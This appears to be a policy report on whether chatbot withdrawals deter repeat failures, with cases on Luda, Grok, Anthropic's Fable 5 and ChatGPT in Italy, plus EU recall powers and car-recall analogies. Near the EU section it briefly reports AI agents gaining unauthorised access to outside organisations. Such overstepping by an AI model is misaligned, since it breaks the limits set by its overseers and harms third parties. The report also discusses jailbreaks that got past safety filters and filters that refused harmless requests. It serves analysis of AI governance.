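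The second version of Luda, released on 27 October 2022, composed its own sentences instead of repeating ones people had written, as the first version could. This made it much less likely to repeat someone's private message. Scatter Lab also replaced identifying details in the training data, obtained fresh consent, and had three people check whether examples were discriminatory. It added software to detect and penalise abusive users, and worked with a government research institute on an ethics checklist.

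Scatter Lab also set a numerical safety target for the relaunch. In a three-week trial that October, 99.56% of a random sample of replies were safe, against a target of 99%, according to Lee's *Controversial AI 'Iruda' on Discriminatory Remarks... Returns After Receiving Better Training*. About one reply in 227 was therefore still unsafe. The first Luda had 80 million conversations within days of its launch. If each was a single exchange, the same rate would have produced about 350,000 unsafe replies. A random sample consists mostly of ordinary conversations, so it is weak evidence of how the chatbot responds when users deliberately provoke it, as they did in 2020. Scatter Lab measured both versions' popularity in the trial and found that users talked to the new one about 40% more each week. Comparable safety figures for the first version would have been more useful here.

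The relaunch is nevertheless the clearest case of a company changing what had gone wrong. Its losses from the withdrawal may be part of the reason. Scatter Lab spent 21 months without the product, paid a penalty and discarded its data, and as a small company it might not have survived a second scandal. But language models improved greatly between 2020 and 2022, so the company might have switched to a model that composed its own sentences even if nothing had gone wrong.

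Scatter Lab's later record is less encouraging. It released Zeta, an app for talking to fictional characters, which gained 2 million users within a year. More than 80% of them were in their teens or twenties, and the app accepted users from age 14. A reporter who tried it for Asia Economy's *Mainly Used by Teens and Young Adults* encountered frequent swearing and a stalker character who hid a camera in a men's locker room. A character in a rival company's app objected when the reporter swore at it.

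Zeta doesn't count as a repeat under the definition used here. The review, published in April 2025, two and a half years after Luda's return, described crude and criminal role-play by characters that users could create, not hatred of minorities or leaked data. The company seems to have learned to handle training data and hateful remarks without becoming equally careful about what teenagers might do with its products.

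### Why xAI's failures kept coming

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had three episodes of antisemitic output from Grok in about six months. In May 2025 Grok cast doubt on the Holocaust and repeatedly brought up false claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa, in reply to posts on other subjects. xAI blamed "an unauthorized modification" to the system prompt and published the prompt, according to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). It also promised that employees would no longer be able to change the prompt without review, and that a team would monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

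Less than two months later, on 7 July, xAI updated the code behind Grok's replies on X, the social network that Musk also owns, and accidentally restored old instructions on how Grok should interpret users' posts. Grok then praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". The update ran for 16 hours before xAI paused the replies, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). Musk said Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts".

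The two incidents had different immediate causes, but in both cases instructions reached the public chatbot without anyone catching them. xAI had promised in May to fix this weakness. In July it responded by removing the old code, reorganising the system and publishing the prompt again. Publishing a prompt helps outsiders find bad instructions in it, but wouldn't necessarily reveal instructions that another part of the software adds.

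xAI's first response in July also suggests that it relied on users to find faults. It credited "the millions of users on X" with helping it to identify problems and update the model quickly, as reported in Bloomberg Government's *Musk's xAI Working to Remove Grok's 'Inappropriate' Posts* (2025). This is the reasoning behind ship-and-patch. It treats the people who read the posts as part of the testing process, although many of them had not chosen to use Grok.

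The pause did xAI very little harm. The company launched its new model, Grok 4, the next day. Within a week, the US Department of Defense announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million, alongside similar ones for Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. That November, in the repeat listed in the table, Grok claimed in French that the gas chambers at Auschwitz were for disinfection, a common form of Holocaust denial.

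Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told Michigan Public that such incidents are a chronic problem with chatbots based on machine learning. That explains why no developer can rule them out, but other leading chatbots used the same basic technology and didn't have three such episodes in 2025, as Grok did. Deliberate choices by xAI probably contributed. The company marketed Grok as less restrained than its rivals, and shortly before the July incident it had instructed Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if it could support them.

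The sexualised images of January 2026 are better understood as a result of those choices than as another accident. In August 2025 xAI released an image and video tool with a "spicy" setting, which produced topless videos of Taylor Swift for a journalist who hadn't asked for nudity. Around the end of December, X users began asking Grok to edit photographs of real women, and in some cases children, to show them in bikinis or see-through clothes, and Grok posted the results publicly. On 9 January xAI limited image generation on X to paying subscribers, and several days later it said it would block edits that put real people in revealing clothing. Later that month, Reuters reporters could still get Grok to make sexualised images in private conversations, even after telling it that the people shown had not consented.

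A company can respond to a faulty update by restoring the previous version and checking the next one more carefully. That doesn't help if people inside the company want the feature and disagree with outsiders about how much risk is acceptable. Investors didn't force xAI to change either, since the company announced in the first week of January that it had raised $20 billion.

xAI may have made Grok less compliant since then, given Grok 4.6's fairly good result in the sycophancy tests described earlier, but those tests didn't cover antisemitism or images.

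Scatter Lab, which withdrew its chatbot for 21 months, changed more than xAI, which withdrew its own for a few days. This fits the deterrence hypothesis, but the companies also differ in size, country, leadership and attitude to offensive speech, any of which could explain why Scatter Lab changed more.

### Why the count can't settle the question

The count of five repeats in seven cases depends heavily on what counts as a repeat, and other definitions are reasonable. All chatbots invent facts, so it may be unfair to count Meta's 2024 failure as a repeat of Galactica. Leaving Meta out gives four in six, and also dismissing Zo's remark about the Quran as too minor gives three in six. Counting any serious public failure would instead add Google, because of its advice to put glue on pizza, and give six in seven. Google could also be added if all racially misleading images counted. In December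 2025, critics found that its newer image tool tended to show white people helping Black children when asked for pictures of aid work in Africa, which is almost the opposite of the 2024 fault.

The seven cases are also unusually famous. Journalists are less likely to cover a company that quietly withdraws a feature and never has the problem again than one that fails twice, so repeats look more common than they are. But journalists also watch Microsoft and xAI much more closely than Scatter Lab, a Korean start-up, so its clean record after 2022 may partly reflect a lack of attention.

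Even a complete list of incidents would be misleading because the number of users has grown so much. If a chatbot has 1 million conversations a day and one in 10 million causes a scandal, there is a scandal every ten days. If the company then makes the chatbot ten times safer but use grows to 50 million conversations a day, there is a scandal every two days, even though the company has become much more careful. Newer chatbots can also do more, including editing photographs, so they can fail in ways that Tay could not.

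There is also no comparison group of similar companies that never withdrew a chatbot, so we can't tell whether the count is high or low. *Ship It, Then Apologize* (Shah, 2026) argues that companies keep releasing too early because the burden of pulling back later falls mostly on other people. Its examples, Tay, Gemini, GPT-4o and Claude Fable 5, come from four different companies, so they are better evidence that companies don't learn from each other's withdrawals than that they don't learn from their own.

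### What incident databases add

Public databases of AI incidents cover thousands of cases, but the main studies that used them in 2025 and 2026 didn't measure how often each company repeated a failure. The closest is by Popchanovska and colleagues, who used a language model to classify the reported responses to 6,893 incident entries from three databases. Depending on the database, between 19.5% and 25.2% of these entries included a restriction or withdrawal. The researchers started with 9,705 entries and found no reported response in most of the others, so the share of all entries was about 14% to 18%. They recorded what news articles reported and did not check whether companies kept their promises or whether the problems came back.

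Companies publish little that would help answer this question. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) examined 962 incidents and found only five reports that were official, proactive responses from a developer or an organisation using the system. In the reports on Tay and Gemini, the companies expressed an intention to learn, but in the researchers' view they didn't say what they were learning or would do differently. This criticism seems slightly harsh on Google, whose longer post named two causes of the Gemini failure. But Google didn't say what its promised tests would measure, so nobody outside the company could check whether it had passed them.

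Legal filings are only a little more informative. Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission must tell investors about their important risks, and can be liable for misleading them. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared such filings with 1,901 AI incidents. In half of the cases, the company didn't warn of that type of risk before the incident or in its next regular filing. In 5% it added a warning only afterwards, and in 1% it revised an existing warning to reflect the incident. These warnings are for investors, so a company could improve its tests without changing the warnings. But the low figures suggest that most incidents don't change what companies officially consider a threat to themselves.

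Allmendinger and colleagues also found that companies had reported fewer than 2% of the incidents in the databases, so researchers depend on journalists, victims and volunteers. The AI Incident Database's page for Scatter Lab lists only one incident with the company as developer, the original Luda. A count based on that page would miss any later failures, including the problems with Zeta.

Counting repeats is difficult even when reports exist. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists as unresolved whether a recurring failure is one incident or several. Grok's sexualised images could count as one incident, or as one for each day, country or victim. The OECD's monitor groups news articles published within about four days of each other, so later coverage of an old failure can appear as a new incident, according to *A pragmatic classification framework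 for AI incident monitoring* (2026). The AI Incident Database sometimes combines closely related events into one entry. A company could therefore appear to have repeated a failure in one database but not in the other.

Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) rule out using their data in *The Agent Incident Registry* to estimate failure rates or the effects of safeguards. They collected 487 records of failures and security flaws in AI agents, which act through other software as well as answering questions. In their main group of 336 records, 24% involved actual harm. When they left out the ten websites that had supplied the most records, the figure rose to 40%, although the agents had not changed. A ranking of companies by repeat failures could shift just as much depending on which bloggers and journalists write about them.

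Repeated testing would be a better method than counting news stories. In 2018 researchers published an audit of three companies' face-analysis software, which made far more errors on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. When researchers tested the products again, all three companies had narrowed the gap. They also tested software from two companies left out of the first audit, and both products made more errors on darker-skinned women than those of the three audited companies. A similar study of chatbots would give the same prompts to a company's models before and after a withdrawal, and to its rivals' models on the same dates.

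## Does a withdrawal ordered by a government have a different effect?

A government can keep a chatbot offline for longer than its developer would choose, so an ordered withdrawal should hurt the developer more than a rollback does. In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to take its newest public model offline for 19 days. In 2023 Italy forced OpenAI to take ChatGPT offline there for about four weeks. Both companies made changes to get their products back online. But a heavier penalty makes a developer more careful before release only if care would help avoid it, and it is doubtful that more care would have prevented Anthropic's withdrawal.

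### How Claude Fable 5 went offline

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one model in two versions. Mythos 5, which can find and exploit software flaws better than almost any human expert, went to a small group of organisations that use it to defend their systems. Fable 5 went to the public, with filters meant to block requests for help with hacking. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company doubled the number of staff working on these safeguards in the month before launch. It also deliberately set the filters to block many requests that were probably harmless.

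The US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private companies helped Anthropic attack the safeguards for thousands of hours. Nobody found a "universal" jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of hacking help. But Anthropic knew people could get past the safeguards in narrower ways. Anthropic reported that the British institute had developed one jailbreak within hours, according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an article from the Washington think tank CNAS.

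On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including those living in the US or working for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it disabled both versions for everyone. Its older models stayed available. According to Stan (2026), in *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, this seems to have been the first time the US government had forced a commercial AI product offline.

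The order was an "is-informed" letter, a private notice from the Commerce Department that a company needs an export licence. The department often uses such letters to stop sales of computer chips to particular Chinese buyers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls this letter's breadth unprecedented.

### The government's reasons and Anthropic's reply

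The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, later told Congress that the order was based on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". S&P Global (2026) reports that he named the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) as the body that assesses such risks. He also said that other departments had not reviewed the order and didn't need to.

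A senior official, speaking anonymously, gave a different reason in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, saying that Anthropic had not taken the request to fix the problem seriously enough. Someone close to Anthropic replied that officials gave no details in their first call and only asked the company to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes. The person also said the company never refused to fix anything.

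The two sides also disagree about how serious the jailbreak was. Fox Business reports that it unlocked the full hacking abilities of Mythos 5. Anthropic says that it exposed none of the abilities that set Mythos 5 apart, and that it yielded a few software flaws and one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw. When Anthropic tested weaker models, several found the same flaws, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Every model it tested could produce the same demonstration, even Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic argued that applying the government's standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

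If Anthropic's tests were fair, its comparison is strong evidence about the results in Amazon's report, but weaker evidence about the jailbreak itself, because someone else might have used the same technique to get more dangerous help. CAISI's researchers could have settled this by publishing their own comparison. Anthropic says they agreed that its safeguards were "extraordinarily strong" both before and after the fix. That is hard to reconcile with an emergency order, although it is Anthropic's summary of the researchers' view.

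### What Anthropic changed

The government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies on 26 June, and lifted the controls on both versions on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and fix them, to work with the government on procedures for future models, and to report malicious activity. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that he could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these promises.

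The most concrete change was a new filter, which Anthropic says blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time and passes the blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The filter also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Within days, users were complaining that Fable 5 had become worse at coding and refused basic questions about biology, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*.

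The 99% figure covers one known technique, so it doesn't show how well the filter would stop a new one. Judging the filter also requires knowing how many harmless requests it blocks, since a filter that blocked everything would score 100%. Anthropic has not said how much that number rose. If weaker models can do the same work, the filter may have made Fable 5 less useful without making anyone much safer.

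Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, so that officials can test both before a wide release. This is the change most likely to make the company more careful. But it had already been working with the government on such tests for nearly two years, and officials had tested Fable 5's safeguards before its launch. The new promise mainly adds time, staff and computing power for this testing.

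Other changes should help Anthropic respond faster after a release. It set up a programme through which outside researchers can report jailbreaks and a team to watch for reports around the clock. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it is also drafting a scale of jailbreak severity, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). The score depends on four things:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
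- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how easily someone can turn it into a working attack
- how easily someone can find out about it.

The draft scale that Anthropic published rates a jailbreak CJS-0 if it adds nothing to what existing tools can do, whatever its other scores. By Anthropic's account, the June jailbreak would have received that rating. The scale would therefore have supported the company's side of the dispute, which is a good reason for somebody else to do the scoring, though it doesn't make the scale wrong. CNAS proposes four fairly similar criteria and wants CAISI and the National Security Agency to apply them.

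### Did rivals release their models more cautiously?

OpenAI was about to launch GPT-5.6 when Fable 5 went offline. On 25 June, Axios reported that two White House offices had asked the company to release the model first to a small group of government-approved partners (*Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, 2026). Axios described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. OpenAI began a limited preview on 26 June and scheduled the general release for 9 July (Holmberg, 2026, *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*).

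The delay of about two weeks came soon after the Fable order and concerned the same kind of risk. But OpenAI restricted the launch because officials asked it to, not because it had learned from Anthropic's experience. The company objected that such a process "keeps the best tools from users", including people who defend computer systems. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that OpenAI agreed because it thought this was the best way to get to a broad release within weeks.

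OpenAI might have agreed even if Fable 5 had stayed online. On 2 June, before either launch, President Trump signed an executive order setting up a voluntary scheme for developers to give the government access to powerful models up to 30 days before release. Fortune (2026) notes that OpenAI called its own restriction voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's. Still, OpenAI had just watched a rival lose its best model, which gave it good reason not to refuse. Kessler later told Congress that developers now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't follow the voluntary route.

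It is less clear that OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 more thoroughly as a result. OpenAI said it had spent several weeks looking for weaknesses before the launch, and some or all of that work must have begun before the Fable order. It also continued testing during the preview. Outsiders don't know what it had planned for those two weeks, so they can't tell how much of this testing was extra.

The order seems to have had little effect on how other companies handle jailbreaks. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* says that the suspension gave Anthropic a strong incentive to open its reporting programme, but that most labs exclude jailbreaks from theirs.

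### When does a penalty make a developer more careful?

A penalty increases precaution only if precaution makes the penalty less likely or smaller. Let q(x) be the chance that a government orders a withdrawal when the developer has spent x on precaution, and let D be what the order would cost the developer. The expected penalty is

q(x) × D.

Suppose a developer spends x dollars on precaution, the chance of a government withdrawal order is q(x), and an order would cost the developer D dollars. The developer's expected loss from an order is then q(x) × D. One more dollar of precaution reduces that loss by −q′(x) × D, where q′(x) is the change in the chance of an order for each extra dollar. If spending more doesn't change that chance, q′(x) is zero and the developer saves nothing by being more careful, however large D is.

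Suppose a withdrawal order would cost a developer $500 million, and an extra month of testing costs $20 million. The table shows how much the extra month would save the developer on average, for each of three ways officials might respond to the developer's care.

| How officials decide | Chance of an order without the extra month | Chance with it | Average saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly on how safe the model is | 10% | 4% | $30 million |
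| Mostly on other things | 10% | 9% | $5 million |
| Without regard to safety | 10% | 10% | $0 |

The developer would pay for the extra month of testing only if officials decided mostly on safety. If they decided mostly on other things, doubling the penalty to $1 billion would raise the saving to only $10 million, and the penalty would have to exceed $2 billion before the saving was greater than the cost of the month. A government that wants more testing can therefore often do more by basing its decisions on safety than by imposing harsher penalties.

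A penalty that doesn't depend on how careful a developer is can still change what it releases. A 10% chance of losing $500 million works like a $50 million tax on each launch, so the developer may launch fewer models. That would prevent some harm, but the developer would drop its least profitable releases, which aren't necessarily the most dangerous.

### Would more care have saved Fable 5?

There is a reasonable case that a government-ordered withdrawal has a different effect. The order followed a real gap in the safeguards, which Anthropic closed in less than three weeks. Anthropic could perhaps have closed it before launch by testing for longer or accepting more blocked requests. The government lifted the controls after Anthropic improved security, so officials seem to have cared about the safeguards.

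The case against is stronger. Anthropic had tested these safeguards heavily and says they were much more effective than those of any earlier model, but it still had to withdraw its model. Rivals' models that could do the same things, according to Anthropic's evidence, stayed on the market. The letter gave no details of the security concern, so Anthropic couldn't tell from it how much more testing would have been enough. Since no developer can rule out every jailbreak, another month of testing might have made an alarming report only slightly less likely.

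Anthropic's relations with the government may also have influenced the decision. The Defense Department had designated the company a supply-chain risk earlier in 2026, after it refused to let the department use Claude for surveillance or autonomous weapons. Just Security notes that this led some people to speculate that the government was targeting Anthropic. Nobody has shown that it was, but if developers suspect it, they will expect testing to protect them less and good relations with officials to protect them more.

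If the anonymous official's account is right, Anthropic could have avoided the order by responding faster and more seriously. Such a response is a kind of care, but it comes after the release. A developer that learned this lesson would have its executives answer the White House's calls at once, but might not change how it tests its next model.

Treating every jailbreak as a failure could even discourage strong safeguards, because a developer can reduce the number of jailbreaks by blocking fewer requests. According to Anthropic, other companies' models found the flaws described in Amazon's report without a jailbreak, while Fable 5 needed one because Anthropic had chosen to block requests that were probably harmless. Officials would avoid this problem by judging models on how much harm they make possible, which both Anthropic's scale and CNAS's criteria are meant to measure.

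The evidence puts the Fable order closer to the second row of the table than the first. The order probably made developers more willing to show their models to officials early, which could improve safety if the officials' tests are good. There is much less reason to think it made developers test more on their own. Carmakers seem to learn less from recalls that a regulator orders than from voluntary ones, and Anthropic called the order "a misunderstanding" on the day it complied.

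At Kessler's hearing, members of Congress from both parties questioned the bureau's approach. Gregory Meeks, a Democrat, complained that the government was making major policy through private letters to individual companies instead of rules that applied equally to all. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies before funding more enforcement. Kessler answered that he didn't think more regulation "equates to more national security". But published rules would strengthen deterrence, because developers would know which precautions would protect them. Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe releases, through a process set out in law.

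The suspension could have cost Anthropic far more than 19 days of lost business. The company had recently filed for a stock market listing, after investors valued it at $965 billion in May. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, points out that the listing would suffer if investors feared the government could switch off its models at any time. A penalty that large should get any executive's attention, so the Fable order's weak point as a deterrent is how loosely it was tied to the developer's care, not its severity.

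### What Italy's order achieved

Italy's order against ChatGPT had a clearer link to what the developer did. On 20 March 2023 a fault let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI fixed it, but ten days later Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, temporarily banned the company from processing Italian users' data, and OpenAI suspended the service in Italy. The authority said OpenAI had not told people how it used their data and seemed to have no legal basis for collecting so much of it to train its models (announcement reproduced in Otto Schmidt's *Stop to ChatGPT by the Italian SA*, 2023).

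On 12 April the authority published its conditions for lifting the ban in a notice titled *ChatGPT* (Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, 2023). OpenAI had until the end of the month to publish a clear explanation of how it used data, change its legal basis for training, and let people correct or delete false information about themselves. It also had to start asking users' ages, plan a stronger age check, and run a public information campaign with the authority.

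ChatGPT returned on 28 April, after OpenAI had expanded its privacy policy and added a form for people to opt out of having their data used for training and a way to request the deletion of inaccurate information. Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy’s Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI offered many of these changes across Europe. One country's order therefore improved the service in many others within a month.

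But these were mostly changes to notices, forms and sign-up pages. They gave people more control over their data but did little to make the chatbot's answers safer, and they applied to a product already in use. The order may have led OpenAI to consider European privacy law earlier when planning later products, but none of the changes would have caught the sycophantic update two years later.

The authority's influence also weakened once the service was back. It later found that OpenAI had not run the information campaign as ordered, and in November 2024 it fined the company €15 million for this and other violations. In March 2026 a court in Rome annulled the fine without deciding whether OpenAI had broken the law. According to PPC Land, European law gives one national regulator the lead in cross-border cases. The Irish regulator had taken on that role in February 2024, after OpenAI set up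 an Irish subsidiary, so the Italian authority could no longer fine the company.

OpenAI had created the subsidiary four days after the data breach and six days before the ban. The court made no finding about its motive, and many American technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland. But OpenAI escaped the fine because of the subsidiary's location, not because it had been careful. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) sums up the record in its subtitle as "One Fine, Zero Survivors". A developer looking at this case would expect to lose a few weeks of service in one country and probably pay no fine.

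### The EU's power to recall a model

The EU's AI Act now gives European regulators a power similar to the one the US government improvised. The Act distinguishes general-purpose models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, from AI systems, which are finished products. Under *Article 93*, the European Commission can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. It can also ask for milder measures, such as better safeguards after an evaluation has found a serious risk. A developer that refuses can be fined. AI systems are mainly the responsibility of national authorities, which can order a company to correct, withdraw or recall a system that endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights.

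The Commission has been able to use its powers over general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini (2026), a law firm. Amendments that took effect on 27 July left Article 93 unchanged but postponed many of the rules for high-risk systems. The rules for systems used in areas such as hiring and credit now apply from 2 December 2027, and the rules for systems built into regulated products such as medical devices apply from 2 August 2028. Until then, national authorities have fewer specific duties to enforce. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the amendments also ban AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent from 2 December 2026, and that the Commission had earlier opened an investigation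 into X over Grok's images under a different law.

By early December 2026 the Commission had not publicly used its power to withdraw or recall a model, but it had begun taking steps that could lead to its use. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). On 11 September, after the incidents with OpenAI's agents, a spokesman warned that the Commission could recall models "in extreme cases" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

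In October the Commission disclosed that it had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) linked these to OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face and to an Anthropic model that had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The Commission's AI Office had found that the documents the companies published voluntarily were insufficient. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the EU AI Act covers these incidents. If it doesn't, the threat of a recall gives developers little reason to be more careful during testing.

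On paper, the European procedure ties penalties more closely to how careful a developer has been than the Fable order did. The law sets out developers' duties in advance, and the Commission can evaluate a model before demanding changes. The AI Office describes talks with developers as its "first tool of choice", so a company would probably have several chances to fix a problem before losing access to the European market.

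Those chances also create a moral hazard. Before demanding a recall, the AI Office can open a formal dialogue, and if the developer offers to reduce a serious risk, the Commission can make that offer binding and close the matter. A developer that expects to settle any problem with a cheap repair has less reason to test for longer, even if a recall would be expensive. The American and Italian orders had a similar weakness, since both ended when the company fixed what officials complained about, but each kept the developer offline for several weeks.

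The Commission's power to recall a model may affect developers even though it hasn't been used, because the threat may make them careful enough to avoid a recall. Better evidence would come from what developers do before their European launches, such as delaying a model until it passes an evaluation or adding safeguards that they leave out elsewhere. The Commission's requests cover outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models, so the answers could provide some of that evidence if the Commission publishes them.

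## Would heavier penalties lead companies to delay or hide a withdrawal?

Heavier penalties could have this effect if they punish the withdrawal instead of the harm. A developer that must pay for the harm its model does has a reason to test before release and act quickly when something goes wrong, but one penalized mainly for admitting a fault has a reason to say nothing. Carmakers take more than nine months on average to recall a car after learning of a defect, and prosecutors have charged two companies with hiding facts from the regulator. New laws require AI developers to report serious incidents, but California's didn't cover OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face.

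### When silence is cheaper

Suppose a week after a launch, a developer finds signs that its model is harming some users. If it withdraws the model now, the harm stops at $20 million. If it says nothing and leaves the model running, the harm reaches $100 million, and outsiders have a 30% chance of discovering the cause and forcing a withdrawal. A withdrawal costs the developer $10 million in refunds and lost customers whenever it happens.

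If the developer must pay for all the harm that comes to light, withdrawing the model now costs it $30 million. Keeping quiet costs 30% of $110 million, or $33 million on average, so the developer withdraws the model. If it instead pays nothing for the harm but loses $50 million whenever it withdraws a model, through a fine or bad publicity, withdrawing costs $60 million and keeping quiet costs $18 million on average, so it keeps quiet. The table adds three variations.

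| What the developer pays for | Chance of discovery | Cost of withdrawing now | Average cost of keeping quiet |
|---|---|---|---|
| The harm | 30% | $30 million | $33 million |
| $50 million for any withdrawal | 30% | $60 million | $18 million |
| $100 million for any withdrawal | 30% | $110 million | $33 million |
| The harm | 10% | $30 million | $11 million |
| The harm, plus $200 million for hiding it | 10% | $30 million | $31 million |

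Doubling the penalty on withdrawal gives developers even more reason to stay silent about a defect. It also encourages testing, because a defect now costs the developer $33 million on average instead of $18 million. But when testing misses a defect, the model stays online and does five times as much harm.

A penalty on harm can also fail. If the chance of discovery is only 10%, the developer hides the defect, even though it would have to pay the full cost if the defect were discovered. It also has less reason to test before release, because it expects a defect to cost $11 million rather than $30 million. An extra penalty for hiding the defect, as in the last row, restores the incentives to disclose and to test.

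Chatbot developers can also restore the previous version without telling anyone. If outsiders were still 30% likely to find out, a developer that pays for harm would expect to lose only $9 million. A secret rollback is better for users than leaving the faulty model running, but people already harmed may never learn why, and rivals can't learn from the mistake. Secrecy is therefore probably a bigger risk than delay for chatbots. Delay is more likely when the developer can't make the change quietly, as with a model that users love, or when the faulty version earns a lot of money.

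Real penalties are a mixture. Compensation for injuries depends on the harm, while embarrassing headlines often begin with the company's own announcement.

### Why AI developers may hesitate to withdraw a model

A developer that pulls a model may lose customers, especially those whose own products stop working. O'Brien and colleagues add that it could face legal claims if its contracts promised a minimum level of service or didn't reserve the right to pull the model. These losses depend on how many customers rely on the model rather than on how much harm it does, so they act like a penalty on withdrawal.

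Withdrawing a model may also prevent little harm if rivals keep similar ones available, or if an open-weight model will soon have the same dangerous abilities.

Several proposals by O'Brien and colleagues would reduce the losses from a withdrawal. Developers could write the right to restrict a model into their contracts, offer an older model as a substitute, and compensate customers for lost service. Customers in critical industries would have to keep a backup. Other proposals would make the decision easier by giving a dedicated team written thresholds for action and the authority to use them. In one of the paper's invented scenarios, a security team shuts down a dangerous model while the chief executive is asleep.

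In a footnote, O'Brien and colleagues also suggest making companies liable if they fail to pull a dangerous model promptly, and pooling the losses of those that do pull one. Shipowners already share large losses through mutual insurance clubs. A club for AI developers would make them more willing to withdraw a model, but also less worried about having to withdraw one, so they might test less. Charging members more if they often withdraw models would reduce this moral hazard, but it would again penalize withdrawal.

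Developers have since adopted some of the paper's organisational ideas, though not necessarily because of it. OpenAI's governance framework, published in May 2026, covers incident response. Its 30-minute limit for dismissing security alarms resembles the paper's proposals, as does Anthropic's round-the-clock jailbreak team. The EU's new product liability rules are close to the proposed liability for acting too slowly. The proposed insurance club still seems to be only an idea.

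### How long carmakers take to announce a recall

US carmakers must give NHTSA a chronology of the events that led to each recall. Astvansh, Ball and Josefy, in *The Recall Decision Exposed*, used these chronologies to measure how long companies took to issue a recall after first learning of a defect. Their study covered 2,120 recalls by 27 manufacturers from 2009 to 2018.

The average was 282 days. Jaguar was the fastest, at 124 days, and Suzuki the slowest, at 733. General Motors averaged 160 days, but its individual recalls took from five days to about seven years.

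Larger recalls took longer. Recalls of fewer than 100 vehicles took an average of 125 days, and those of more than 500,000 took an average of 571. Recalls that NHTSA had influenced were slower than voluntary ones in nine of the ten years. Astvansh and colleagues suggest that NHTSA may step in after a manufacturer has delayed. They also cite a 2017 study by Eilert and colleagues, which found that carmakers took longer to recall cars with more severe defects after NHTSA had opened an investigation.

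Carmakers that feared the cost of a recall would behave this way, but there are other explanations. The largest recalls involved nearly twice as many steps as the smallest, so they may have been harder to investigate. Delay can also make a recall larger, because the factory may keep building cars with the defect.

The companies themselves supplied the starting dates, so their delays could have been longer than they appear. Astvansh and colleagues checked the dates against 1.6 million complaints from the public and found an earlier matching complaint for only 21 recalls. That is reassuring about defects that drivers had reported, but complaints can't show whether a company's engineers knew about a defect earlier and kept it to themselves.

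Publicity can speed up recalls. In their separate study of news coverage, Astvansh and colleagues found that negative reports about a carmaker's safety made it especially likely to recall cars voluntarily, while positive reports had no such effect. A plausible reason is that staying silent no longer protects a company's reputation once a danger is in the news. Carmakers whose products the media rated highly responded less.

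AI developers can act much faster when users complain right away, as OpenAI did with its sycophantic update. The car data are a better guide to defects that users don't notice and that the developer may be the only one to know about.

### What General Motors paid for hiding a defect

General Motors (GM) sold cars with an ignition switch that could slip out of position while the car was moving, cutting off the engine and disabling the front airbags. Its engineers knew before production began in 2002 that the switch was too loose. In 2004 and 2005 the company considered a fix but rejected an improvement to the key that would have cost less than a dollar per car.

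By spring 2012, GM staff knew that the faulty switch could stop airbags from working and that people had died in crashes where this may have happened. NHTSA's rules gave GM five days to report a safety defect, but GM took about 20 months. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Attorney of the Southern District of New York Announces Criminal Charges*, some employees delayed the recall until GM could "fully package, present, explain and handle" the problem. Meanwhile, GM dealers kept selling used cars with the switch and certifying them as safe. These employees seem to have treated announcing the problem as a danger to the company, as a developer does when it is penalized for withdrawing a release.

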